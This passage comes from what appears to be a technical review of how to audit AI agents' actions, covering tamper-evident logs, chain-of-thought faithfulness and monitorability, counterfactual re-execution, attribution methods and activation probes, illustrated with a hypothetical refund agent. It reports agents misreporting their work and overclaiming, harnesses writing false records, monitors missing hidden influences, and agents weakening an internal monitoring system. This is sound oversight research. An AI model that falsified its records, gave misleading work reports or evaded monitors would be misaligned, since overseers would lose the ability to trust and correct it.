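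An editor can also recompute entry 3, which makes the chain consistent again. The auditor can then detect the edit only by comparing the last hash with a copy of the original, 29fd, kept where the editor can't reach it. An outside copy also protects against someone cutting off the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like one that stopped earlier. If the retailer sent the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party every hour, an insider could secretly rewrite only the entries added since the last copy.

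A secret key makes rewriting the log harder, because nobody can compute valid hashes without it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including edits, deletions and reordering, and the chain detected all 500 attempts. But the attacker never had the key, and none of the attempts cut off the end of the log. Anyone who can check a keyed hash can also forge one, because both require the same key. Digital signatures avoid this by using a private key for signing and a public key for checking.

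Merkle trees let an auditor check one entry without receiving the whole log. The software hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that the $80 refund is one of a million entries, the retailer would disclose that entry and about 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20), from which the auditor can recompute the root. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines such a tree with a hash chain and anchors the log on a blockchain, so that an outsider can verify selected events while the rest stay encrypted. In the prototype described in *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), recording an event and sealing it with a Merkle hash took only about 0.8 milliseconds.

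### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on four levels:

| Level | Protection | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No means of verification | Any change |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | A change to an entry's contents, if someone gets past the storage controls |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry's hash depends on the one before | A full rewrite, if nobody outside holds the last hash |
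| 3: signed | A third party can check signatures on entries or batches | A false entry that the signer signed |

The protection covers only changes made after someone applies it. If the retailer signs last month's log today, the signature can't show whether someone changed the log last week.

Even at level 3, nothing proves that an entry was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

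### A valid log can still be incomplete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent log is signed, hash-chained and passes every check. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which without another record, such as one identifying the program that sent the email.

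A short proof shows why examining the log more closely would not help. Imagine two possible histories of the refund agent:

- It makes two refunds, both with approval.
- It makes the same two refunds and a third without approval, which its software never records.

Both histories produce the same log, with the same hashes and signatures. The claim "every refund had approval" is true in one history and false in the other, but any rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both. The rule can avoid a wrong verdict only by returning "undecidable".

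Zhao points out that a claim such as "every refund was approved" is easier to disprove than to confirm. One authenticated refund disproves it if a complete approval log contains no approval for that refund. Confirming it requires evidence that every refund was recorded.

Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and asks again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that this or a similar rejection had left tool calls out of the records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

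Readers often miss such problems. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place, one model flagged 49 percent of the altered copies and 5 percent of the originals. Groups of three human annotators, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37 percent of the altered copies and 10 percent of the originals.

### Comparing the log with the world

An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with what actually changed. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, turns this into a formal test. It starts with a snapshot *s*₀ of everything the agent can change, such as a set of files, and takes another, *s*₁, after the run. Let

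*D* = the changes between *s*₀ and *s*₁

*S* = the actions that the log lists as approved and successfully executed

The log passes if

*π*(*D*) = *π*(*S*)

where *π* keeps only the operation and target of each item, and counts repeats. Every observed change must have a matching record, and every record must have a matching change. The test catches four kinds of failure:

| Failure | Refund example | What the comparison finds |
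|---|---|---|
| Bypassed gate | A payment reaches the ledger without going through the approval gate | A change with no record |
| Forged record | The log lists a refund that never took place | A record with no change |
| Silent failure | The payment fails, but the log lists it as successful | A record with no change |
| Wrong target | An approved refund for one order goes to another | One unmatched item on each side |

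Counting repeated entries matters when an action is retried. If the payment system had paid the $80 on both attempts, the ledger would contain two refunds, but the log would show only one successful payment.

Metere applied the test to 27,000 simulated runs. A fifth were clean, and each of the others had one of these four failures. The test caught every failure and raised no false alarms, as expected, because the experiment injected exactly the failures that the definition covers. The result shows that the software applies the definition correctly, but gives little evidence of how many real problems it would catch.

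Some errors pass the test because *π* discards the details. If the harness had paid $8,000 instead of $80, the operation and the order would still match. The retailer could fix this by including the amount in the comparison.

The original $80 refund could also pass, because the ledger and the log would each show one payment. The formula for *S* selects records of successful execution and relies on the software to write them only after an approval, so an auditor should also trace each execution record to its approval.

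Comparing the snapshots misses other acts. An agent that read every customer's address and sent the list elsewhere would leave the retailer's database unchanged. An email changes the recipient's inbox, which the retailer can't inspect, and a file that the agent creates and deletes during the run appears in neither snapshot. Conversely, when employees edit orders while the agent is running, their changes appear in *D* without a matching entry in the agent's log.

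For reads and messages, something outside the harness has to record the act as it happens. A mail gateway can do this for email, and a database's access log can for reads. Dai and colleagues built a more general version, a ledger outside the harness that records its exchanges with the model, the processes it starts and the files it changes. They compared this ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and anything found only in the record had been fabricated or changed.

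In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found genuine omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. False alarms depended heavily on the rules for text that a harness legitimately adds. On an earlier set of 115 unaltered records, the rules chosen in advance flagged 37, but only one was still flagged after the researchers added more exceptions. A retailer would probably need to adjust this method to its own harness before using it.

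Another experiment used a harness that changed a failing test result to a pass before sending it to the model. The false result appeared in both the harness's record and the recorded model traffic. The process log still contained the failing program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

An operator who controls both the harness and the ledger could falsify both. The model provider's copies are a partial check. In this experiment, they matched the ledger for all 708 model calls.

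### Keeping the agent away from the record

A model can misreport what it did as well as what it read. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that added code to set up database tables and reported that the tables would now exist when other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors as before.

Inaccurate self-reports by agents are a recurring problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which such reports made up 22.58 percent of the misalignment episodes found. The share of all sessions with such a report could be much lower. Because agents' reports can be wrong, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the plan and report, which the agent writes, from the log of tool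 calls it executed.

The harness is a better recorder than the model because it copies tool calls and results directly. It can have faults, as SWE-agent does, but engineers can find and fix them in ordinary code. The model's report is still worth keeping as evidence of what the agent told the user.

The agent must also be unable to change the record. An agent that can run shell commands can edit any file its account can write to, which may include its own log. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. It is safer to run the recorder under a separate account, preferably on another machine, and let the agent's software submit entries but not edit or delete them. The agent should also have no access to the signing key.

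Rhodes and Kang go further and make recording a condition of acting. In their design, the model only proposes actions, and a gateway allows or denies them. Only a third component, the effector, has credentials to change anything. Before making a change, it must send an entry to the recorder and receive a sealed acknowledgement. Every change the system makes is therefore recorded before it happens, provided that only the effector has the credentials and the recorder's signing key is safe.

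They treat completeness as an assumption about how an organisation runs the system, which cryptography can't guarantee. The retailer's shared support account would violate that assumption, because any program with the login could pay a refund without creating a record.

### Telling "did not happen" from "was not recorded"

An entry written before a payment shows that the effector was about to pay, but the system could crash before the payment is made. The effector therefore needs to add a second entry recording the outcome. The same applies to longer phases of a run, such as a permission check or a handover to another agent. Nian and colleagues suggest marking when each phase starts and ends, because without markers a phase that never took place looks the same as one the software failed to record.

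For the refund's permission check, numbered entries with such markers would support different conclusions:

| What the log contains | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Start, end and result | The check ran |
| Start only | The check began, but it crashed or its result is missing |
| Neither marker, and a gap in the entry numbers | Nothing, because the missing entries could be the check |
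| Neither marker, and no gap | No check ran, if the software always logs the start of a check |

The condition in the last row is hard to verify. Entry numbers show when someone has deleted an entry, but not when an event never reached the log, because events are numbered only once they reach it. Nian and colleagues describe the distinction as an open measurement problem.

Two other emails in Zhao's example show why the record must be complete. The firm's policy required a person to approve each email in advance through an authorisation server. For one email, the server's log was complete and contained no approval, so the email violated the policy. For the other, the agent's log named no approval, but the firm had lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. The lost log might have contained an approval, so the auditor should report that email as undecidable and the lost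 log as a separate failure.

### What can be recovered without logs

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes implicit execution tracing, which uses a planted signal to identify which agents wrote a text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the tokens it generates. An auditor with the keys scores short stretches of the text against each key and looks for places where the best match changes.

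With four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. Language models working from the text alone got less than 33 percent right. The best method that relied only on wording got 73 to 77 percent right, so the planted signal accounted for only part of the accuracy.

The much lower figure of 21 to 24 percent, for transcripts without agent names, is the success rate for the harder task of naming the agent that caused a failure. With the names in place, three ways of using a language model for this task were right in only 33 to 54 percent of cases. Even with the signal, the success rate for finding the step where the failure occurred was only 4 to 15 percent.

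*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hides an identifier in an agent's choices of tools or subgoals rather than in its wording. A verifier can recover the identifier when some steps are missing, but needs the remaining logged choices and their probabilities.

Neither method replaces logging. Implicit execution tracing assumes that the agents cooperate. Its signal gradually disappears under heavy rewriting, and it isn't designed to withstand deliberate removal or forgery. Most importantly, knowing who wrote a text doesn't restore information the text never contained. If the retailer lost its logs but kept a long report by the refund agent, an auditor might be able to confirm which agent wrote it. But the auditor could learn about the outdated help page, the missing $50 limit and the lack of a permission check only if the report mentioned them.

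## Finding out how the model interpreted its input

The refund agent paid after compaction had dropped the $50 limit and a search had returned the outdated $100 limit. The retailer can't tell from the record whether the agent applied the $100 limit or would have paid with no limit.

Four kinds of evidence can help:

| Evidence | What it measures | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote before acting | The raw reasoning text, which some providers withhold | A reader's time or a call to another model |
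| Altered re-execution | How far the action depended on part of the input | The saved context and the same model | Hundreds or thousands of model calls |
| Cheaper estimates | Which passages fit or support the action | The saved trace | Seconds per question |
| Activation readings | What the model's internal state encodes, and sometimes what it affects | The model's activations, and usually its weights | Little computation for a simple reading, but much expert work to validate it |

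### What the model wrote before it acted

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. The refund agent's chain of thought might read, "The help page sets the limit at $100, so this refund needs no approval." This may not answer the retailer's question, because the model generated this text too, and it may not describe how the model reached its decision. The reasoning is faithful only if it reflects the computation behind the action.

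In the usual test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 measurements by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young tested 12 openly available models in 41,832 runs and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depended on the scoring method, with three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases giving results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

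How often a model reports a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A help page would presumably count as a helpful hint, so the refund agent might not report that the page influenced it.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

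- The model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification. The hint test can reveal this.
- Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can alter or delete parts of the text and see whether performance drops as expected.
- The exact wording carries information that a reader wouldn't notice. Researchers can paraphrase the text and see whether the model does worse.

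The retailer may not have the text that these tests examine. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) reports that the provider's interface returned only a summary of the Claude 4.5 models' reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary can leave out hedging and changes of mind, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

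The final answer is a poor substitute for the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when the reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint, the answer omitted it in 55.4 percent of cases. In 11.8 percent of all cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

Even faithful reasoning from the refund agent would reveal more about the outdated page than about the missing $50 limit. The reasoning could refer to the page, but the limit was no longer in the context, so at best it might show that the model had looked for a limit and found only one.

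### Whether a monitor can use the reasoning

Imperfect reasoning can still be useful if a person or another model can read it and detect the behaviour they care about. Researchers call this monitorability, and it depends on the reader as well as the text.

Duzan and Stickland measured how often a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its choice by running the same tasks with and without a nudge, an irrelevant detail that pushed the model towards one option. In one set of tests, seven models made everyday choices such as which flight to book. When the nudge was a casual remark, a monitor reading the reasoning detected its influence in only 16 percent of the cases where the choice had changed. When the user told the model to act on the nudge and hide that it had, the monitor detected the influence in 62 percent of such cases, because the instruction tended to appear in the reasoning. The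 monitor was told exactly which nudge to look for, so these figures may be higher than a monitor would achieve in ordinary use.

Telling the models to focus on practical factors cut detection from 16 to 5 percent, but the remarks still changed their choices almost as often. A retailer that told its agent to "focus on the policy" might similarly remove an influence from the agent's reasoning while it still affected the decision.

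Detection was much better in coding tasks, at 93 percent for casual remarks. It also rose from 12 to 51 percent when the model had to connect several facts before the nudge could affect its choice, on the tests that allowed this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites another benchmark in which monitors similarly did worse when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it. The refund agent would probably be easier to monitor than the flight choices, because a refund limit is an obvious thing to write about when deciding on a refund, though this hasn't been tested.

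A monitor can also misjudge reasoning that contains all the information the monitor needs. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's security analysis of it, and the correct answer, and asked them to grade the analysis. The jury graded analyses from three models and labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. In one case, all three jurors accepted a claim that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in the programming language C, would cause a memory overflow. The claim was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same character.

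In another test by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer. However, a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the test gave no evidence that the reasoning had helped.

Recent models may be harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models." Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than past models, though still legible. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, although its scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving.

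The reasoning is still an easy place to look for possible causes. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) uses a language model to search an agent's reasoning for phrases such as "According to the KB" (knowledge base), which point to the document behind a decision. It identified the right step in 72.7 percent of 60 synthetic failures. A second model then opens the documents to check whether the suspected content is outdated or missing. The retailer could sensibly follow the same order, using the reasoning to pick a likely cause and then testing it.

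### Changing the input and running the model again

Altered re-execution tests whether the action depended on the suspect. Let *a* be the action, *C* the full context and *c* one component of it, such as a retrieved page. The effect of that component is

effect(*c*) = *P*(*a* | *C*) − *P*(*a* | *C* without *c*)

Estimating these probabilities takes many runs because sampling can give different outputs for the same context. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) applies the same idea to a single outcome. Under its definition, an input change caused an outcome if the outcome occurs with the change and would not have occurred without it, with other settings fixed. A page that affected the model's reasoning but did not change its decision therefore did not cause the decision.

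Suppose the retailer runs the payment decision 100 times in each of four contexts, with payments going to a sandbox. Here are some invented results:

| Context | Unapproved refunds in 100 runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 90 | 3.0 |
| Outdated page removed | 4 | 2.0 |
| Page kept, $50 limit restored to the summary | 12 | 3.2 |
| Page kept, its limit changed from $100 to $60 | 7 | 2.6 |

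The standard error of a rate *p* estimated from *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The page's effect is 90 − 4 = 86 percentage points, with a standard error of √(3.0² + 2.0²) ≈ 3.6. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 93 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

Without the page, the agent nearly always asked for approval even when its context contained no limit, so losing the $50 limit was not enough to cause the payment. Restoring the limit would also have prevented most of the payments, with an effect of 78 points. The two effects add up to 164 points, more than 100, so they aren't shares of the blame. Most of the unapproved refunds required both faults, and repairing either one would have prevented them.

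The last row is evidence of how the agent interpreted the page. When the page gave a limit below $80, the agent usually asked for approval, which suggests it was comparing the refund with the limit. If it had taken any page about refunds as encouragement to pay, changing the number should have made little difference. The retailer could strengthen this test by trying limits of $79 and $81.

The retailer can also use these rates to judge whether the page caused the original refund. Without the page, only about 4 percent of runs would have ended in an unapproved refund. So of every 90 such refunds made with the page present, at least 86, or about 96 percent, depended on it. The original refund was very probably one of these if the retailer tested the same model with the same settings.

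The tester can remove the page by deleting its text, replacing it with an irrelevant page of the same length, or repeating the search without it so that another passage takes its place. Deleting the text also shortens the context, which might itself affect the model. Repeating the search best shows what would happen if the retailer cleaned up its document store.

The tester should also start the new runs at the point where the page first entered the context. If the agent had written "the limit is $100" in its reasoning several steps before the payment, removing the page just before the final step would leave that sentence in place. Starting earlier makes the runs longer and requires simulated responses from any tools the agent then uses.

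### Searching for an unknown cause

The retailer already suspected one component. If it hadn't, it could have used leave-one-out, which removes each component in turn and measures the effect. This takes a lot of computation. With 40 components, a context of 100,000 tokens and 100 runs for each version, the model would have to process about 400 million tokens, although caching could reduce the work.

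Testers who can see the model's token probabilities can avoid most of the repeated runs, because one pass through the model gives the probability of the recorded action. *The Why Behind the Action* uses these probabilities to score the sentences in each suspicious component. For a sentence *s*, it calculates

drop(*s*) = log *P*(*a* | *C*) − log *P*(*a* | *C* without *s*)

hold(*s*) = log *P*(*a* | *s* alone) − log *P*(*a* | *C*)

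and adds the two. Here *C* is the context up to and including the suspicious component. The drop is large if the action becomes much less likely without the sentence. The hold is close to zero if the sentence alone makes the action about as likely as the whole context does, and strongly negative if it doesn't.

In an example similar to the retailer's, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund. The method traces the refund to a memory of earlier refunds that had received high ratings. Nothing in the run had failed, so a search for errors would have found nothing.

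In eight constructed cases, human annotators chose the sentences they thought had most likely contributed to the action. The method's top-ranked sentence was one of these 94 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for leave-one-out. The test therefore measures agreement with human judgement, which could be wrong about what influenced the model.

ContextCite is another popular method. It removes many random combinations of components, measures how likely the model's original output is each time, and fits a formula that predicts this from which components are present:

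score ≈ *b* + *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ

Each *m* is 1 if the component is present and 0 if the tester removed it. The weight *w* is the component's attribution score. The fitting procedure favours formulas in which most weights are zero, on the assumption that only a few components matter.

### When removing a source changes nothing

Leave-one-out can miss a cause that appears twice. Suppose a memory entry had also stated the $100 limit, and the agent paid in 90 percent of runs with one or both copies present and in 4 percent with neither. Removing either copy alone would leave the rate at 90 percent, so the page and the memory entry would both score zero.

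ContextCite does better because it sometimes removes both copies at once. Suppose a simplified version fits the payment rate directly and keeps each component half the time. The payment rate is 90 percent with the page and 47 percent without it (the average of 90 and 4), so the page scores 43 points. The memory entry scores the same, which identifies both copies. But the formula adds up separate contributions and can't represent that either copy is enough, so it would predict a payment rate of about 112 percent when both are present. The hold score also helps here, because each copy would make the payment likely by itself.

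What the model learned in training causes a similar problem. If the $100 limit had been on the retailer's public website for years, the model might have learned it already and keep paying even with the page removed from its context. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this by training three open models on one set of cybersecurity documents and withholding a second set. They asked the models questions with three passages from each set in the context, and compared four attribution methods, including ContextCite and an approximation of leave-one-out.

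The methods' rankings of the passages changed considerably after the training, although the passages did not. Scores adapted to predict which passages the model had already learned were correct at most 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A low score can therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

The same experiment shows that passages can substitute for one another. With the largest model, the three passages that one method ranked highest were enough to recover all the accuracy gained from the full context. But removing those three lost only 44 percent of that gain, because the other three could supply much of the same information.

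If the agent would have paid without the page, the retailer can conclude from such a low score that deleting the page won't stop the payments, but not that the page's content had nothing to do with them. Before ruling out a document as a cause, a reviewer should search the context for other copies of its content and ask the model about the refund limit without any documents.

### Cheaper estimates

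Rerunning the model may cost too much for a company that wants to check thousands of actions, and it is impossible if the provider has retired the model. Some methods therefore estimate the source of an action from the trace alone.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* does this with small open models that stand in for the agent's own. The auditor asks a question about an action, and the method constructs an alternative action that lacks the feature in question. For example, if the auditor asks where an order number came from, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number. A small model reads the trace and compares the two. The method then computes a gradient, which shows how sensitive that comparison is to a tiny change in each token of the trace. Each token's score is

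*w*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ exp(*R*ᵢ/*τ*)

where *a*ᵢ is this sensitivity, *R*ᵢ is the token's similarity in meaning to the auditor's question, and *τ* sets how much the similarity counts. Combining the token scores gives a ranking of the steps in the trace. This takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, whereas leave-one-out averaged 41 forward passes and ContextCite 64.

The paper tests the method on A3Bench, a benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' actions, each with one annotated source. A system that combined three small models found the right source for 64.5 percent of 1,041 held-out questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best large commercial model in the comparison, found it for 60.4 percent when asked directly. Stronger models were available by late 2026, so this narrow lead may not have lasted.

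The differences between types of question are more interesting than the average:

| Question | Three small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed this action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure affected this action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

For the refund, "Which policy let the agent pay without approval?" should lead to the outdated page, while "Where did the $80 come from?" should lead to the order lookup. A method that returns a single most important step for the whole action will answer at least one of these questions incorrectly.

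The small models did badly on values because they often chose a later mention of the value. In one example, an agent took a ZIP code from a customer's order history at step 12 and reused it in another update at step 17. The method chose step 17. Such mistakes made up 73.3 percent of its errors on values. Ordinary code can help by searching the trace for the first appearance of the ZIP code, although a common number like 80 might occur in several unrelated places.

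The source that annotators marked may not be what influenced the agent's model. Small models that were worse at predicting the agent's actions were sometimes better at finding the marked sources, which suggests that the method works partly by identifying which passages ought to justify an action. If the refund agent had ignored the outdated page and paid for some other reason, the method might well have chosen the page anyway.

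*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) goes further in this direction. It compares each sentence an agent writes with the documents in its context, without modelling the decision at all. It finds the passage in each document that is closest in meaning to the sentence, then picks the document with the closest passage. It also attributes part of each sentence to the model's own knowledge, and a larger part when the match is weak. It never reruns the agent's model, and in replayed sessions it took about a second per turn on a graphics processor.

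Its accuracy is moderate. In a test on 71 annotated sentences from ten Chinese question-answering cases, it correctly identified the type of source (the user, a web page or the model itself) 66 to 79 percent of the time, depending on which model wrote the answers. Comparing each output sentence with every sentence in every document was less accurate, at 41 to 57 percent. A web page with thousands of sentences is likely to contain a close match by chance, which led this second method to attribute sentences to web pages instead of the user's short message.

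Hou and colleagues present LMLineage as a way to find which input sentences caused which output sentences, but similarity shows only that a passage supports a sentence. If the refund agent told the customer, "Your refund is within our $100 limit," LMLineage would probably find the outdated page. It would find the same page if the model had already decided to pay and then used the page to justify the decision. The payment request contains little more than an order number and an amount, so it has almost no text to match with a policy.

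A reviewer can still use support to check quickly whether the agent told the customer something that no document in its context supported. But the reviewer can't use it to predict what the agent would have done without a given document.

### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can examine these for information missing from the model's output. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* recommends this when neither the model's reasoning nor its answer acknowledges an influence.

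The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise something from the model's activations. For example, a probe might detect whether the model is treating a payment as one that needs approval. Running a probe adds almost no computation. If an activation is a list of 5,000 numbers, a linear probe needs 5,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 14 billion parameters needs roughly 14 billion. Most of the effort goes into collecting labelled examples and establishing what the probe has learned.

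Li and colleagues' experiment shows why the second part is hard. They trained probes on the activations of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as it reread its own analyses of 200 pieces of code. The probes detected whether an analysis contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability, scoring between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But classifiers given only the text scored about as high. The probes may therefore have detected only the content of the text, which an investigator could learn by reading it.

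A probe for the refund agent would have the same problem. The outdated page is in the context, so the activations would probably encode "$100" whether or not the model used that amount to decide.

Researchers test whether an encoded feature affects a model's output by changing the feature and watching the output. Li and colleagues neutralised the part of the activations that their vulnerability probe relied on, which changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same to each of five random parts changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. This is some evidence that the feature affects the verdict, but the difference from the random changes is small.

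Activation patching tries to find where in the model an influence acts. The researcher runs the model with and without the influence, copies activations from the clean run into the influenced one, and measures how far the answer moves back. Li and colleagues calculate

*R* = (*m*(patched) − *m*(hinted)) / (*m*(clean) − *m*(hinted))

where *m* is the model's preference for the correct answer over the hinted one. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original preference, and 0 that it did nothing. They applied this to questions on which an expert's supposed endorsement had made the model switch to a wrong answer. None of seven analyses established a single place in the model that controlled the effect. The influence might be spread across the network, or the methods might be too weak to find it.

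Attribution graphs aim to give a fuller account. They connect features inside the model, which researchers try to label with recognisable concepts, and show how strongly each feature contributes to the next from input to output. Li and colleagues cite graphs that Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025 but don't test the method themselves. For the refund, a convincing graph might run from the "$100" on the page through a feature for spending limits to the payment request. It would still be a hypothesis until someone suppressed the limit feature and saw the payment become less likely. Each graph covers only one output and an expert has to interpret it, so the method suits a serious incident better than routine checks on thousands of refunds.

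*Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) describes additional training meant to make such readings easier. The training improved how well both reasoning monitors and activation probes predicted safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. It could help with future runs, but it can't help explain a past refund, because the retrained model is not the one that made it.

All these methods need access that a company renting a commercial model usually lacks. Running a probe requires the model's activations, and patching requires the ability to change them during a run. The retailer could use an open model instead, or the provider could run a probe and return the result. In the second case, the retailer would have to trust a result it couldn't check.

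### When the evidence agrees or conflicts

Agreement among the four methods is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. If the agent writes, "The help page sets the limit at $100," LMLineage will match that sentence to the page. A language model asked to find the source will probably choose the page too, because it reads the same sentence. These two results count as one piece of evidence, and both would be wrong if the model had written the sentence to justify a decision it had already made. Altered re-execution can go wrong in other ways, so its agreement adds much more.

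Conflicts can be informative as well:

| Finding | What the retailer could reasonably say |
|---|---|
| Removing the page stops the payments, but the reasoning doesn't mention it | The page made the difference and the reasoning left it out |
| The reasoning cites the page, but payments continue without it | The page wasn't necessary; another copy, prior knowledge or a separate reason may have been enough |
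| A cheap estimate picks the page, but removing it changes nothing | The page supports the payment, but there is no evidence that the payment depended on it |
| A probe detects the $100 limit, but changing that feature has no effect | The model encoded the limit, but there is no evidence that it used this feature to decide |
| Removing the page stops the payments, but patching finds no single location | The page made the difference by an unknown mechanism |

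To keep such claims from going beyond the evidence, Li and colleagues propose listing the links each claim depends on, such as the link from the model's computation to its written reasoning, and noting whether anyone has tested them. A claim is justified if the evidence supports every link. If some links are only assumed, the claim is conditional on them, and if testing has failed to support a link, the claim isn't justified.

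By this standard, the retailer could say from the invented re-execution results that the outdated page caused nearly all the unapproved refunds in its tests, and that the agent's behaviour changed with the limit printed on the page. It could say the same about the original $80 refund only if the provider hasn't changed the model since. None of these runs shows whether the model noticed the page was old and decided to follow it anyway. To start investigating that, the retailer could add a prominent "out of date" label to the page and see whether the agent still pays.

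## How much fuller records improve the explanation of failures

The retailer knew which refund had gone wrong and which help page to suspect, but someone who opens the trace of a long failed run often knows only that it failed. Identifying the component and the step at which a run went wrong is called failure attribution. Researchers have tested it on hundreds of failures, in some cases after removing part of the record, so their work tests fairly directly whether explanation depends on good records.

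An attribution method gets two scores. Component accuracy is the share of failed runs in which it names the component that the annotators held responsible. A component may be a separate agent or one part of an agent, such as its planner. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which it names the exact step. Step accuracy is usually much lower, since a run may have a handful of components but dozens of steps.

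### Which step is decisive

Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. If *Z* is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run that would have followed from correcting step *t*, then

*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 }

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead choose the earliest step at which failure became inevitable:

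*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z* = 0 for every possible continuation after *t* }

The component at fault can differ between the two definitions. Suppose one agent makes up a fact at step 5 and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 7. Correcting step 5 would have saved the run, so under the first definition the agent that made up the fact is at fault. But the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error, so under the second definition the checker is at fault.

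For the $80 refund, the first definition probably points to the compaction that dropped the $50 limit, because restoring the limit prevented most unapproved payments in the retailer's invented tests. The second points to the payment request, because the agent could still have asked for approval until then. Both definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, which annotators generally judge by reading the trace, without rerunning anything.

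### Removing parts of the trace

To measure how much complete records help, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant from 220 failed runs of three existing systems:

- Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task (85 failures);
- Magentic-One, which has a fixed team led by an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work and hands it out (91 failures);
- SWE-agent, the single coding agent described earlier, whose planning and tool use count as separate components (44 failures).

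A program between each system and its language model recorded every request and reply, so the traces contain the input to each step as well as its output. They also contain metadata, including the task, each agent's instructions and tools, and the system's design and code.

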